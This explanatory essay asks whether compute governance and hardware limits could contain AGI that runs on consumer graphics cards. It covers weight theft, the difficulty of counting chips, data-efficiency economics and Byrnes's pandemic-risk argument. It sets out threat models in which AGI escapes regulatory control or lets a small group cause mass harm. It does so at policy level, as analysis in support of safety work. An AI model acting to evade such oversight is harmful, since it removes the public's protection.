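Rules on training would still work if training an AGI required a data centre but running it did not, because only large companies could produce one and regulators could inspect it before release. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But if someone stole or published the finished weights, anyone with a suitable graphics card could run a copy, and the training rules would not apply to them. Protecting the weights would then matter as much as monitoring the data centres.

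Chips are hard to count even in data centres. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but describes that figure as reliable only to within a factor of ten, because smuggling and remote use of foreign chips are hard to measure. Gaming cards in private homes would be far harder to count.

Nobody knows where a safe hardware limit would be. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* starts from the view that a Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, is almost certainly safe and that the ten largest supercomputers are not. Nuclear engineers can calculate how much uranium they can safely keep together, but there is no such method for computers. *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* adds that an ethical AGI might need more hardware than an unethical one, so a limit between the two would allow only the unethical one. A commenter replied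 that a limit high enough to allow any superintelligence has already failed.

Byrnes thinks it would help only slightly if governments knew where the giant data centres are and what they run. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that the important research consists of small experiments that people publish openly, and he doesn't expect governments to regulate those. The best delay he can imagine would come from a group that is far ahead, keeps its algorithm secret and uses its lead for safety tests. He thinks this could gain months but not years.

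### Do larger systems stay ahead?

If a gaming card can run a human-level AGI, a data centre can run either a far more capable one or millions of copies. Some people therefore think the balance of power between careful large organisations and careless small ones matters more than what one card can do.

Work on data efficiency gives some support to the idea that large organisations would keep their lead. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, describe an AI system's performance as a function f of its amount of data d. A method that makes each piece of data worth a times as much changes it to:

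new performance = f(a × d), where a > 1

"Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency" describes two effects of training methods that need less data. The access effect is that a small firm can reach a given level of performance with less data. But a firm that already has a lot of data also gets better results from it, which is the performance effect.

Large firms may gain more from better data efficiency even when their performance improves less. If a better system makes users 5% more active, a firm with a billion users earns far more from it than a firm with a thousand. Small improvements to an already reliable system can also be valuable. A system that succeeds 99% of the time completes 99 tasks on average before its first failure, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time completes 999. If being first matters most, better data efficiency doesn't help a small firm overtake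 a large one, because every firm's results improve and the order stays the same.

Tucker and colleagues left the cost of computing out of their model. If methods that need less data require more computing, as most of the large gains so far have, small firms benefit less than the access effect suggests. An algorithm that needed less data and ran on a gaming card would help them much more.

Byrnes accepts that larger AGIs will stay ahead, but he argues that some harms depend on absolute ability. His example in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* is a new pandemic, which he thinks one or a few AGIs could cause if they could do science at von Neumann's level. A more capable AGI elsewhere would prevent this only if its owners used it to protect everyone else. Byrnes doubts they would, because governments and companies already have plenty of capable people and still haven't banned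 research that makes viruses more dangerous.

Whether defenders can keep up depends on the kind of attack. Tucker and colleagues point out that a program that finds security flaws helps attackers break into software but also helps developers fix the flaws before release. A software company can send out a repair in days, whereas new vaccines and better ventilation take much longer to reach everyone. Defenders would have more time to prepare if large clusters reached human level a year or more before gaming cards did. If a small group reached human level first, defenders might have almost no time.
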